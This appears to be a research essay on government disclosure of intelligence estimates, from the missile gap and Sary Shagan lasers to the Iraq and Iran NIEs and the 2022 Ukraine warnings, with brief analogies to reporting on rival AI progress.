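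The information would have mattered more in 1942. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that Britain had it by then and blames the British for not sharing it with the Americans. That summer, a source at the Norwegian plant reported that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig, which suggested small experiments. But only some reactors need heavy water, and a country can also make a bomb by enriching uranium, which needs none. An honest analyst in 1942 could have concluded only with low confidence that Germany was limited to small experiments, and that would probably not have stopped the American bomb project.

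Publication was hardly an option at any point, since an announcement about a German bomb would have drawn attention to the American one. The realistic choice was whether to tell the scientists. Groves, who controlled what they knew, was also responsible for finishing the bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any government-run project to build very advanced AI have its own division to track adversaries' progress. That could put the project's director in Groves's position, though the proposal also includes a board of technical experts with power over key decisions and a protected channel for dissent.

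### The missile gap

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, a committee under H. Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report on the country's defences. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*, a collection of material from the period, recounts that the Washington Post ran a front-page story that December under the headline "Secret report sees U.S. in grave peril". The government kept the report secret until 1973, so the newspaper's readers could not examine the assumptions behind this frightening conclusion.

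The intelligence agencies' forecasts were just as alarming. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, they expected the first few operational Soviet ICBMs in 1959 and 100 about a year later. *What did the CIA know*, a page on the enthusiasts' website The Living Moon, dates the forecast of 100 to 1959, though 1960 is fairer, and says the agencies expected 500 by 1962. Their later estimates were lower but all still too high.

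| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBMs expected | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | About 1960 | 100 | At most 4 |
| August 1958 | By 1962 | 500 | A few dozen |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50 to 100 | 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 4 |

The Living Moon counts only one actual launcher, but historians usually count four in 1961, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. Even the September 1961 estimate, which drew on satellite photographs, was two and a half to six times too high.

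The analysts had mostly worked out what Soviet factories could produce if missiles had top priority. But the first Soviet ICBM was enormous and took hours to prepare for launch, so Moscow built very few and waited for a better design. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production, and the forecasts made his boasts sound credible. Analysts could make a similar error with AI if they used the number of chips a rival was able to buy to infer what models it had built.

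Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap, because American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since July 1956 without finding any ICBMs deployed outside the test range. He did not publish this evidence because the flights were secret and violated Soviet airspace, and he did not want to provoke Khrushchev by advertising them. The evidence was also incomplete, since the planes had photographed only part of the territory where missiles might be. In May 1960 the Soviet Union exposed the flights by shooting down a U-2 and displaying the wreckage, but Eisenhower still withheld the findings.

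As in Dye's model of disclosure, outsiders therefore could not tell whether the government had reassuring photographs, useless ones or none, and a bare denial sounded like an administration defending its record. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. He won by about 0.2 percent of the popular vote, so almost any issue could have decided the election, and nobody can show that the missile gap did. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, Eisenhower told Congress that the gap looked like a fiction, but he still offered no evidence.

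Roswell Gilpatric, the new deputy secretary of defence, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off", because the United States was ahead (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, 1986). McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House, and the story lasted three days. Gilpatric may have simplified the sequence, since the agencies still estimated in June that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. He was also unreliable on other dates. He told WGBH he thought he first saw photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on Sunday 13 October 1962, but the 13th was a Saturday, and the plane took the photographs on the 14th. In March 1961, while the true Soviet number was still in dispute, Kennedy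 asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs.

Satellite photographs largely settled the argument. The first successful American spy satellite returned film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had enough coverage to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and favoured a higher number.

### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

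Gilpatric made the new view public on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia (*Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1961). Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Gilpatric listed American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of ICBMs. He claimed that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by attacking first.

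He gave no count of Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites. He came closest to discussing his sources when he said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts (Real Time 1960s, *Kennedy spokesman*). The government thus released its judgment of the military balance and supported it with facts about its own forces, without exposing the satellites. The following month, the White House considered repeating the message in a presidential statement on nuclear tests. Smith circulated a draft that denied the United States had lost its military lead (Smith 1961, *Memorandum from Smith to National Security Council, November 11*).

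Gilpatric told WGBH that the speech was related to the Berlin crisis and to discussions with NATO allies. The administration wanted to reassure the allies and, after its failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs that April, to show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak. One common account of the Cuban missile crisis holds that the speech helped push Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. He had pressed the West over Berlin by claiming a missile force he did not have, and the speech exposed the bluff to his allies and rivals. He could not build enough ICBMs quickly, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba. The Soviet plan of 1962 called for about 40 launchers there. Because he had only a few dozen ICBM launchers at home, this would roughly double the number of missiles able to hit the United States. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he wanted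 to protect Cuba, but also that the missiles would have equalised the balance of power.

Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had, so he learned from the speech only that the Americans knew too and were prepared to say so publicly. The argument therefore depends on the damage to his prestige and bargaining power, which is hard to measure. The Americans could have told him this privately, without informing his allies, but that would not have reassured NATO's voters.

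The timing is also weak evidence that the speech led to the missile deployment. Khrushchev decided to send the missiles in spring 1962, about seven months after the speech. By then the United States had stepped up covert operations against Cuba, and its own missiles in Turkey were becoming operational. It was also building hundreds of new ICBMs, which would have alarmed Moscow whether or not Gilpatric had spoken. Khrushchev withdrew his year-end deadline over Berlin on 17 October, four days before the speech, which counts against the rival claim that the speech forced him to back down there.

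The speech probably made Soviet weakness harder for Khrushchev to tolerate, but his other motives were strong enough that he might have acted without it. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that a government should keep its superiority secret. It better supports the view that a government exposing a rival's weakness should consider what the rival might do to repair it.

### Lasers at Sary Shagan

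American warnings about Soviet beam weapons began before the Pentagon adopted that view. In 1977 Major General George Keegan, who had just retired as head of Air Force intelligence, publicly claimed that Soviet particle beams could tip the strategic balance. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) describes how President Carter and his defence secretary publicly disputed Keegan's claims. The Reagan administration later made similar claims.

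Its main outlet was *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet that the Pentagon first issued in 1981 and published annually from 1983. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, calls it propaganda designed to boost support in Congress for military spending. If so, not everything in it suited that purpose. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article, also titled *Soviet Military Power*, pointed out in December 1981 that the first edition's material on accurate Soviet missiles did not seem to strengthen the case for the administration's plan to put new missiles in fixed silos, which accurate missiles could destroy.

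The U.S. Department of Defense made the best-known claim in the 1985 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, writing that the Soviet Union had "two ground-based lasers that are capable of attacking satellites in various orbits". An artist's drawing showed a domed building at Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan, firing a beam into the sky. Elsewhere in the booklet, the department more cautiously described lasers that "could be used to interfere with" satellites. The booklet gave no probabilities and mentioned no disagreement among analysts.

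The CIA's secret estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985), which the agencies approved in the same month as the booklet, acknowledged "large uncertainties" because evidence was limited. The agencies judged that lasers at two Sary Shagan facilities had "the potential to function" as antisatellite weapons. In a longer secret estimate that December, the CIA and other agencies wrote that one facility might be able to damage a satellite's structure up to an altitude of between 100 and 400 kilometres, and vulnerable components up to between 500 and 3,000 kilometres, depending on the assumptions. They also noted that laser technology had other uses, such as radar and identifying objects in space.

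| Subject | Secret estimates, 1985 | Published booklet, 1985 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sary Shagan lasers | Potential to function as antisatellite weapons | "Capable of attacking satellites" | Lasers far too weak in the building visitors saw |
| Prototype antisatellite laser in space | Even chance of a test in the early 1990s; one dissent put it low | Possible in the late 1980s | No such test |
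| Ground-based laser defence against missiles | Probably not operational until after 2000 | Unlikely this century, but possible by the early to mid-1990s at high risk | None deployed |
| Laser workforce | About 10,000 people in all laser work, only some of it relevant to weapons | Over 10,000, listed under the high-energy laser programme | No reliable count |

The analysts also became less confident over time, but the public had no way to notice. In the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1983), the agencies gave a "high" probability, defined as 60 to 90 percent, that the Soviet Union would test a laser weapon in low orbit by the early 1990s. By 1985 they had reduced this to about even. In the December estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, calling the chance low and adding that the agencies had for years predicted such tests much too early. That last point was perhaps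 the most useful one in the estimate for anyone deciding how far to trust it, but it stayed secret for decades.

In the 1983 edition of the booklet, the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that the Soviet Union could launch a prototype space laser in the late 1980s or very early 1990s. The 1986 edition made almost the same forecast, that it could have one by the end of the decade. "Could" is compatible with a probability of 20 percent or 80 percent. The 1986 edition also softened the claim about Sary Shagan, describing lasers able to damage "some components of satellites", but did not tell readers that the claim had changed.

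The Soviet defence ministry had answered the first edition in 1982 with a counter-booklet, *Whence the Threat to Peace*. It catalogued American weapons and disclosed very little about Soviet ones, so it could not refute specific claims. Soviet scientists were somewhat more effective. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov says American opponents of missile defence cited a 1986 book by him and his colleagues in congressional debates. But secrecy rules had prevented the scientists from using all their arguments.

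In a February 1987 memo to the Communist Party leadership, *Reference note*, Velikhov proposed letting Americans into the building. He wrote that the laser claim was influencing Congress and American allies, and that the British foreign secretary had said it finally persuaded him to support participation in Reagan's missile-defence programme. Party staff advised against a visit. In their reply, available in translation from the National Security Archive as *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, they wrote that one laser looked "like a museum item" and the other had low power. They expected visitors to conclude either that Soviet technology was backward or that the hosts were hiding something better. They also saw no reason to prove that the country lacked a weapon.

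Another difficulty for the staff was that Soviet officials had publicly said the site was only for tracking satellites, but any specialist would see that the second laser simulated aiming a weapon. Both governments had published incomplete accounts of the same building. The leadership rejected Velikhov's proposal within a week.

### What the visitors found

Velikhov finally brought ten Americans to Sary Shagan on 8 July 1989. One of them, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, wrote in a report printed with Velikhov's article that they had expected something like the 2-megawatt laser at an American test site. They found 19 ruby lasers with a combined average output of about 100 watts and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser similar to one an American company sold to industry. According to *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989), only 1 or 2 kilowatts of the carbon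 dioxide laser's output passed through the optics. The computers used 1960s technology and punch cards. The staff had tried to track a satellite fitted with a special reflector but failed to follow it continuously.

Von Hippel calculated that even a perfect 20-kilowatt beam would be much weaker than sunlight by the time it reached a satellite. This can be checked from the peak intensity of an ideal beam, which is roughly PA/(λ²R²), where P is the beam's power, A its area as it leaves the mirror, λ its wavelength and R the distance. A 20-kilowatt beam 0.3 metres wide, with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres, would deliver about 140 watts per square metre to a satellite 300 kilometres up, compared with about 1,360 from sunlight. With the 1 or 2 kilowatts that actually got through, it would deliver between 7 and 14.

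The Pentagon did not accept the findings. Its spokesman said there was "no change in our estimate" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says*, 1989). The Pentagon was asking Congress for $94.5 million that year for similar weapons and used the Soviet capability as a justification. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, objected that the group had seen only part of a much larger complex.

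He had a point, since the visit lasted about three hours and the group included no laser experts. CIA analysts told the visitors afterwards that there might be a second laser facility at the range. But American intelligence experts confirmed from photographs that the group had seen the building in the booklet's drawing. Any laser hidden in that building would have had to direct its beam off a single uncooled mirror, exposed to dust, which a powerful beam would have burned. The visitors could therefore say a good deal about that building but very little about the rest of the Soviet programme. A huge, empty underground room nearby showed that the Soviet Union had once planned a much more powerful laser and abandoned it early.

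The Pentagon was right about another site. It stated in the 1985 booklet that a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Soviet leaders denied this for years and admitted it in 1989. Hoffman found that a Soviet official had acknowledged the violation in an internal memo in 1986. In its booklets, the Pentagon treated the radar as one of several signs that Moscow might be preparing to defend the whole country against missiles. According to a 1986 CIA report that Hoffman describes, the radar filled a gap in the early-warning system, and the builders had chosen the illegal location because it was near transport and cheaper. The CIA did not release this more mundane explanation until 2000.

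### Two errors with different remedies

The radar case combined both errors, since the government published the alarming interpretation and withheld the reassuring one. The two errors still need different remedies. To correct a false fear, a government has to release something it would prefer to keep secret. Gilpatric did this in a speech that gave a conclusion and a list of American forces, and Eisenhower could perhaps have made a similar speech in 1960, although with less evidence. A government may hold back to protect a source, as with the U-2, or because an official's programme depends on the threat. The public cannot count on the rival to correct the record either. Khrushchev wanted his missile force to look large, and the party staff in Moscow did not want to reveal how weak their lasers were.

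A government can make an alarming public estimate more honest without revealing more secrets. In 1985 the Pentagon could have told readers that analysts saw an even chance of a space-laser test, that one agency thought a test unlikely, and that earlier predictions had been premature, all without identifying an informant or a satellite. The estimate would still have been wrong, because the secret assessments also overrated the lasers at Sary Shagan, but readers would have known to treat it cautiously.

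Pressure to publish more often helps mainly when officials are withholding good news. Some proposals would require an annual report on Chinese AI. Such a law could make officials publish a finding that China is behind, but it could also give them a yearly opportunity to publish alarming estimates without stating their doubts, as officials did in *Soviet Military Power*.

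## Published summaries of the Iraq and Iran estimates

On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies approved a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Three days later the CIA published a white paper on the same subject. Congress was a week away from voting on whether to authorise a war, and voters could read only the white paper. Governments have since released enough of the secret text to compare the two line by line, which is rarely possible with a selective release. In 2007 the agencies published the key judgments of an estimate on Iran almost word for word, partly to avoid repeating what they had done with Iraq, but many readers still misunderstood the judgments.

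### One paper for two purposes

Work on the white paper began before work on the estimate. A committee of senior officials at the White House asked for a public paper in May 2002, and a CIA analyst wrote a first draft that month. In September several senators asked for the estimate, and one of them, Richard Durbin, also asked for a public summary of it. Officials at the National Intelligence Council thought the summary in the May draft was weak, so they replaced it with an edited version of the estimate's key judgments.

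The white paper therefore had to serve as both the administration's public account of the threat and a summary of what the agencies believed, and readers had good reason to treat it as the latter. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller's comparison for the Carnegie Endowment, *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), found that the editors had cut "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so that opinions read as facts. The other changes are easier to see claim by claim.

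| Claim | Secret estimate | Dissent | White paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Part of "compelling evidence" of a uranium enrichment effort, in most agencies' view | Department of Energy and State Department: probably not for enrichment | "Most" specialists say enrichment, "some" say conventional weapons |
| Small drone | Probably intended to deliver biological agents | Air Force: mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts" say biological agents; no other use given |
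| Biological weapons | "We judge" that all key aspects of the programme are active | None | All key aspects are active |
| Attack on the United States | Iraq is holding back for now, but would probably try if it feared an attack that threatened the regime | None | No judgment on when Iraq would attack, but a new phrase about possible use against the US homeland |

### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Such tubes can be used as the bodies of artillery rockets or as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the form used in bombs. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges.

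The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed. Its analysts pointed out that the tubes' walls were three times as thick as those of known metal rotors. They accepted that Iraq could adapt the tubes with enough work, but one compared this to turning a Yugo, a cheap small car, into a Cadillac. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them. Its dissent, printed in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), cited the huge quantities, the way the Iraqis tested the tubes and their unusual lack of secrecy. The bureau also doubted that Iraq had restarted a coherent nuclear programme at all.

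The CIA's white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), said that all intelligence experts agreed the tubes "could be used in a centrifuge enrichment program". This was accurate, but the agencies disagreed about what Iraq intended to do with the tubes. The paper added that most specialists thought they were for enrichment, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers would probably have taken "some" to mean only a few specialists. The "most agencies" cited in the estimate included two that collect intercepts and images but do not analyse every kind of evidence. The four agencies that did were split two against two, and the centrifuge experts were among the dissenters.

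Council officials later said they did not name disagreeing agencies in public papers because the country concerned might learn which cover story Americans would believe. That risk is real in general, but it is a weak excuse here because the white paper had already disclosed that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. Congress would have learned a great deal from knowing that these specialists worked for the Department of Energy, and Iraq would have learned little more than it already knew.

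The estimate was selective too. A chart in it compared the tubes with two old centrifuge designs but left out the rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. It also gave the wall of one centrifuge design as 2.8 millimetres thick, although the designer said his walls were no more than 1 millimetre thick. The secret text could therefore have misled even the members of Congress who were cleared to read it.

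### The drones and the biological weapons

The estimate described a small Iraqi drone as probably intended to deliver biological agents. Air Force intelligence, which was mainly responsible for analysing drones, objected that its small size strongly suggested reconnaissance, though it could in principle carry such agents. The white paper deleted the objection and kept only the words "most analysts", which hint at a disagreement without revealing its subject. It also added "especially if used for delivery of chemical and biological warfare (CBW) agents" to a sentence on the places Iraqi drones could threaten.

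No agency dissented on biological weapons, so the editors had no minority view to remove. They cut "we judge" from two findings and added "including potentially against the US Homeland" to a sentence about ways of delivering anthrax and other agents. According to the estimate, Iraq would probably attempt attacks on the United States if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge, but the public text omitted these conditions.

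Some of the editing made Iraq look less dangerous. The public key judgments left out the judgments that there was an even chance Iraq's programme included smallpox and that it had probably developed genetically engineered agents. They also omitted a report that Iraq had tried to buy route-planning software and mapping data that could help it target the United States. The estimate attributed this report to "special intelligence", a term for intercepted communications, so the editors may have left it out to protect a source.

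The body of the white paper gives a range of 100 to 500 tonnes for Iraq's chemical agents, although Carnegie Endowment also lists this range among the omissions. The summary has only "a few hundred". The white paper leaves out the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. The editors made a similar change to the description of the evidence as a whole. In the estimate, the agencies acknowledged that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. In the white paper's discussion section, the editors wrote that Iraqi concealment meant such information was "yet to be uncovered", which implies that there was something to find.

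### Confidence in the wrong places

The editors removed a box rating the agencies' confidence in selected judgments. The agencies had high confidence in the central judgment, that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, so restoring the box would have made readers even more certain of something false.

The box would have been more useful for judging whether Iraq was likely to use the weapons. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use them, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share them with al-Qaeda. For a legislator deciding between war and containment, these questions mattered as much as which weapons Iraq had.

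In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, Tenet wrote that the judgments on Saddam's decision-making were left out to avoid showing Saddam how Americans expected him to act or where American intelligence was weak. This is a better argument than the one about the tubes, since a leader who knows an enemy's expectations can exploit them. But in the same letter, written before the vote, Tenet declassified part of what the white paper had omitted, including the judgment that Iraq appeared for now to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. If that judgment was safe to release then, it had probably been safe to publish a few days earlier.

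### What the Senate inquiry found

After the invasion of March 2003, American teams found no stockpiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent a year examining the estimate and the reports behind it. Its report of more than 500 pages concluded that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

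The committee's staff traced each claim back to its sources. Most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curve Ball, to whom American intelligence had never had direct access. The agencies gave the committee no reports that Iraq intended to use its small drones for chemical or biological attack, so the Air Force's footnote had been closer to the evidence than the main text. The committee thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some old weapons, but it criticized analysts for presenting their suspicions as fact.

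Doubt therefore disappeared in two stages, first when analysts turned raw reports into an estimate and again when officials turned the estimate into a white paper. A white paper faithful to the estimate would have shown that the experts disagreed about the tubes and the drone, but it would still have told the public that Iraq had biological weapons.

The committee reached three conclusions about the white paper itself. Removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Omitting the dissenters' names had given readers an incomplete picture, since the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the leading experts on the disputed points. The phrase about the US homeland had conveyed a level of threat inconsistent with the estimate.

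When the committee's staff asked why "we judge" had been removed, officials told them it was "purely for stylistic reasons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The officer in charge did not know whether the paper would appear in the name of the intelligence agencies or of the whole government, and he thought readers would wonder who "we" were. He had a note from May 2002 giving the analyst this advice, so he did not invent the explanation after the war. But officials could have expressed doubt without "we". A 1998 white paper on Iraq used the word once and still included "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". Style also cannot explain the deleted Air Force dissent or the added phrase about the homeland.

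The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments. If it was right, ordinary editing under a tight deadline can cause much of the damage that people usually blame on deliberate deception. The damage lasted until at least 2022, when some allies doubted American warnings about Ukraine because they remembered Iraq.

### What later releases added

The public could not compare the two texts until July 2003, four months after the invasion. The White House then released the secret key judgments and a few other passages during a dispute over President Bush's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. An appendix from the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints these excerpts and marks the words missing from the 2002 version, so readers can quickly see how much a few deletions changed.

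The excerpts also showed where doubts appeared in the estimate. Reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger and other African countries were on page 24, but the State Department bureau's view that such claims were "highly dubious" was on page 84, in an annex about the aluminium tubes. Even a reader with full clearance could easily have missed it if they were busy.

The CIA kept most of the remaining text secret for years. In June 2004 it answered a request for the document with 93 pages. The National Security Archive (2004) reported that only 14 of them contained any text, nearly all of it already public. About a decade later the agency released a much fuller version. *The CIA Just Declassified the Document That Supposedly Justified the Iraq Invasion* credits the release to a request by John Greenewald, who runs the Black Vault, a website of declassified documents. Readers could then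 study the estimate itself instead of relying on its summary and the Senate committee's quotations. The releases show that the objections were in writing before the war, but the version published at the time omitted most of them.

### The sentence about Iran

In 2005 the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Congress then asked for a new estimate, and by June 2007 the analysts had a nearly final draft with much the same judgment. New intelligence that summer changed their minds on one point. They spent months checking whether Iran had planted the intelligence. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, according to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a case study that the CIA published.

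The key judgments, released on 3 December 2007, opened with the agencies' new judgment, made with high confidence, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote to this sentence in ODNI's *Iran* (2007) defined the programme as work on designing and building a weapon, and any secret conversion or enrichment of uranium. It excluded enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian.

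That exclusion mattered a great deal because a bomb requires both a design and a supply of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the supply usually takes longer. Iran had stopped its design work but was still installing centrifuges at its declared plant at Natanz, work that had led the UN Security Council to impose sanctions in 2006. The agencies still thought Iran would probably be able to make enough material for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, hardly a change from their earlier view. They also judged, in the second half of the opening sentence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

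Treverton points out that the key judgments never explained that the supply of fissile material, not weapon design, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. Specialists already knew this, but a newspaper reader who saw that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program" would naturally have thought the danger had passed.

### Why officials released it

The agencies had not planned to publish any of the Iran estimate. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had signed a policy against declassifying key judgments on 24 October 2007. When the agency heads met to approve the estimate on 27 November, they first decided to keep it secret. The agencies opened the estimate with the judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program because their rules called for highlighting changes in judgment, and because they expected their readers to be officials who knew the subject.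 President Bush overruled the policy a few days later.

He had several reasons. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, thought it right to tell other governments that the assessment had changed, because American diplomats had spent years using intelligence to persuade them that Iran wanted a bomb. Vice President Cheney said that everything leaks. Stephen Hadley, the president's national security adviser, worried that members of Congress might accuse the administration of hiding good news, since they knew the 2005 conclusion and would receive the new estimate.

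There was also a legal reason to publish, although the government's public explanation emphasised that its understanding of Iran had changed. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Congress had already called for an unclassified summary, provided that it protected sources and methods. Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that the request was over a year old. McConnell's policy therefore conflicted with what Congress wanted well before the president made his exception.

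Hadley could still have asked for a clearer public version, but he told Treverton that he felt trapped, because Congress would compare any new wording with the secret text and accuse the White House of manipulating intelligence again. The officials made only trivial changes. They had learned from the Iraq white paper to copy the original faithfully, so the public version kept its specialist shorthand.

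### Sanctions and military options

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later wrote that support for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. The analysts had concluded that international pressure was the main reason for the halt, and had meant to show that diplomacy could work, but the release reduced the pressure that diplomacy depended on.

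The loss of momentum was temporary. The Security Council adopted further sanctions in March 2008, three months after the estimate's release, and much heavier ones in 2010. No one knows how much stronger the 2008 measures would have been without the estimate.

The estimate also made an attack harder to justify to the public, because the president's own agencies had reported that the weapons programme had stopped. Bush complained in his memoirs that it had tied his hands militarily. Some members of Congress had wanted the estimate because they feared he was preparing for war, and they would have seen this as a benefit. Neither side can prove that he would have attacked without it.

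### The critics and the authors

John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the United Nations, asked whether the estimate's opening sentence was its most important point and, if not, why it came first. He thought the estimate's authors had either tried to influence policy or failed to notice how explosive the sentence was. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a Heritage Foundation critique from January 2008, criticized the estimate for burying an extremely narrow definition in a footnote. It also repeated Bolton's charge that several of the estimate's authors were former State Department officials with old, benign views of Iran.

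The charge of bias is the weaker of the two. The June draft had kept the harsher judgment of 2005, and the analysts changed it only after new information arrived. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, said he had questioned the two main authors in his office for several afternoons and demanded that they prove their case. He said they did.

The complaint about the definition is much harder to answer. Fingar argued in defence that the analysts had written carefully for an expert audience, and that spin replaced serious discussion after the release. Both points are fair. But Treverton, who thought Bolton's attack was overheated, agreed with him about the first sentence and found it hard to believe that nobody foresaw its effect, at least on Congress.

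Other critics disputed the content. Henry Kissinger suggested that Iran had stopped the programme because American troops had just invaded two of its neighbours, whereas the analysts had credited the exposure of Iran's undeclared nuclear work. The two explanations are compatible, and the published text gives too little evidence to choose between them. Some critics also asked how quickly the agencies would notice a restart, since they had taken four years to notice the halt. The analysts shared this worry and had only moderate confidence that the programme was still stopped in mid-2007.

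The main finding has held up fairly well. Senior American intelligence officials repeated it until at least 2012, and in 2015 the UN's nuclear inspectors also concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had ended in 2003, although some work continued until 2009. The part about secret enrichment looks weaker, because the footnote's definition included covert enrichment work, and in 2009 the United States revealed that Iran had spent several years building a hidden enrichment plant near Qom.

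### What a summary has to keep

The Iraq white paper misled people by removing doubts expressed in the secret estimate, and an editor with access to that estimate could have fixed this by restoring the missing words. The Iran text included caveats, dissents and a page explaining its terms, but readers had to look in a footnote to learn what its main noun meant. Copying an estimate faithfully therefore preserves its doubts but can leave a key definition where readers may miss it.

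Treverton recommends that analysts assume their key judgments will become public and write them with enough context from the start. He thinks the Iran text should have opened with a prominent warning that it was not about the civilian programme. Hadley suggested a pie chart with a slice for each question, sized by how much that question mattered. In 2007 the slice for enrichment would have been larger than the slice for weapon design, and readers would have seen at once that the good news concerned the less important question.

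The following illustration is invented. Suppose that a secret estimate finds a rival ahead on one measure of AI. A misleading summary might read:

> The rival has taken the lead in AI.

A sound version would be longer:

> The rival's best released model is likely to outperform our best released model on software tasks. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which rests on our own tests of both models. The agency that ran the tests disagrees, because the rival's model may have trained on the test questions. We did not compare chips or military use, and we know little about the rival's unreleased models. Last year we judged that the rival was about a year behind.

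The short version states a judgment as a fact, as the Iraq white paper did, and does not name the measure on which the rival leads. Adding "we judge with high confidence" would still leave the measure unnamed.

The longer version includes who disagrees and why, so readers can see that the objection comes from the people who know the tests best. It also describes the evidence. This might have helped in 2002, when disclosing that the claim about mobile weapons plants rested mainly on one informant would have weakened it more than any change of verb. Where such a disclosure could expose a source, the government can still say that its reporting is limited. A selection of true items can still mislead, so the summary should also mention any important evidence against its conclusion.

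A newspaper may print only the first sentence of a summary, so that sentence has to include the limits of its claim. The sound version therefore puts "best released model", "likely" and "software tasks" in the first sentence rather than in a footnote.

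## The disclosures before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

In November 2021 Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the ambassadors of the 30 NATO countries that Russia might soon invade Ukraine. Several of them doubted it, partly because they remembered Iraq. Over the next three months the United States and Britain repeatedly published secret findings about Russia's plans. Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, notes that American officials called this the most aggressive campaign of its kind since the Cuban missile crisis. The main warning was correct, so supporters of strategic declassification often cite the case. But Russia invaded anyway, and the only evidence for several of the campaign's claimed benefits is what officials themselves have said.

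### From private warnings to the Washington Post

American agencies first noticed a large build-up of Russian troops near Ukraine in April 2021. The alarm faded when Moscow announced a withdrawal, then returned during Russia's unusually large military exercise that September. In mid-October President Biden's advisers showed him intercepts, informants' reports and satellite images that pointed to a winter attack on several fronts. They expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days and replace President Volodymyr Zelensky's government. Jones draws heavily on interviews that officials gave to Politico and the Washington Post after the invasion, so this account relies largely on the memories of people who had correctly predicted it.

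Biden first used the intelligence in private. At a summit in Rome at the end of October, he described some of it to the British, French, German and Italian leaders, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In early November he sent William Burns, the CIA director, to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin. For this trip the agencies prepared a "downgrade", a partly declassified version of the October briefing, according to *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024), a TIME article based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials. Burns spoke to Putin by telephone and left Moscow believing that Putin had already decided to attack. Haines recalled that when Biden heard of the Europeans' doubts, he told his officials to start sharing intelligence.

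Ukraine made the first public disclosure in November, when its military intelligence service released a map of possible Russian attack routes. The United States released a similar map almost two weeks later.

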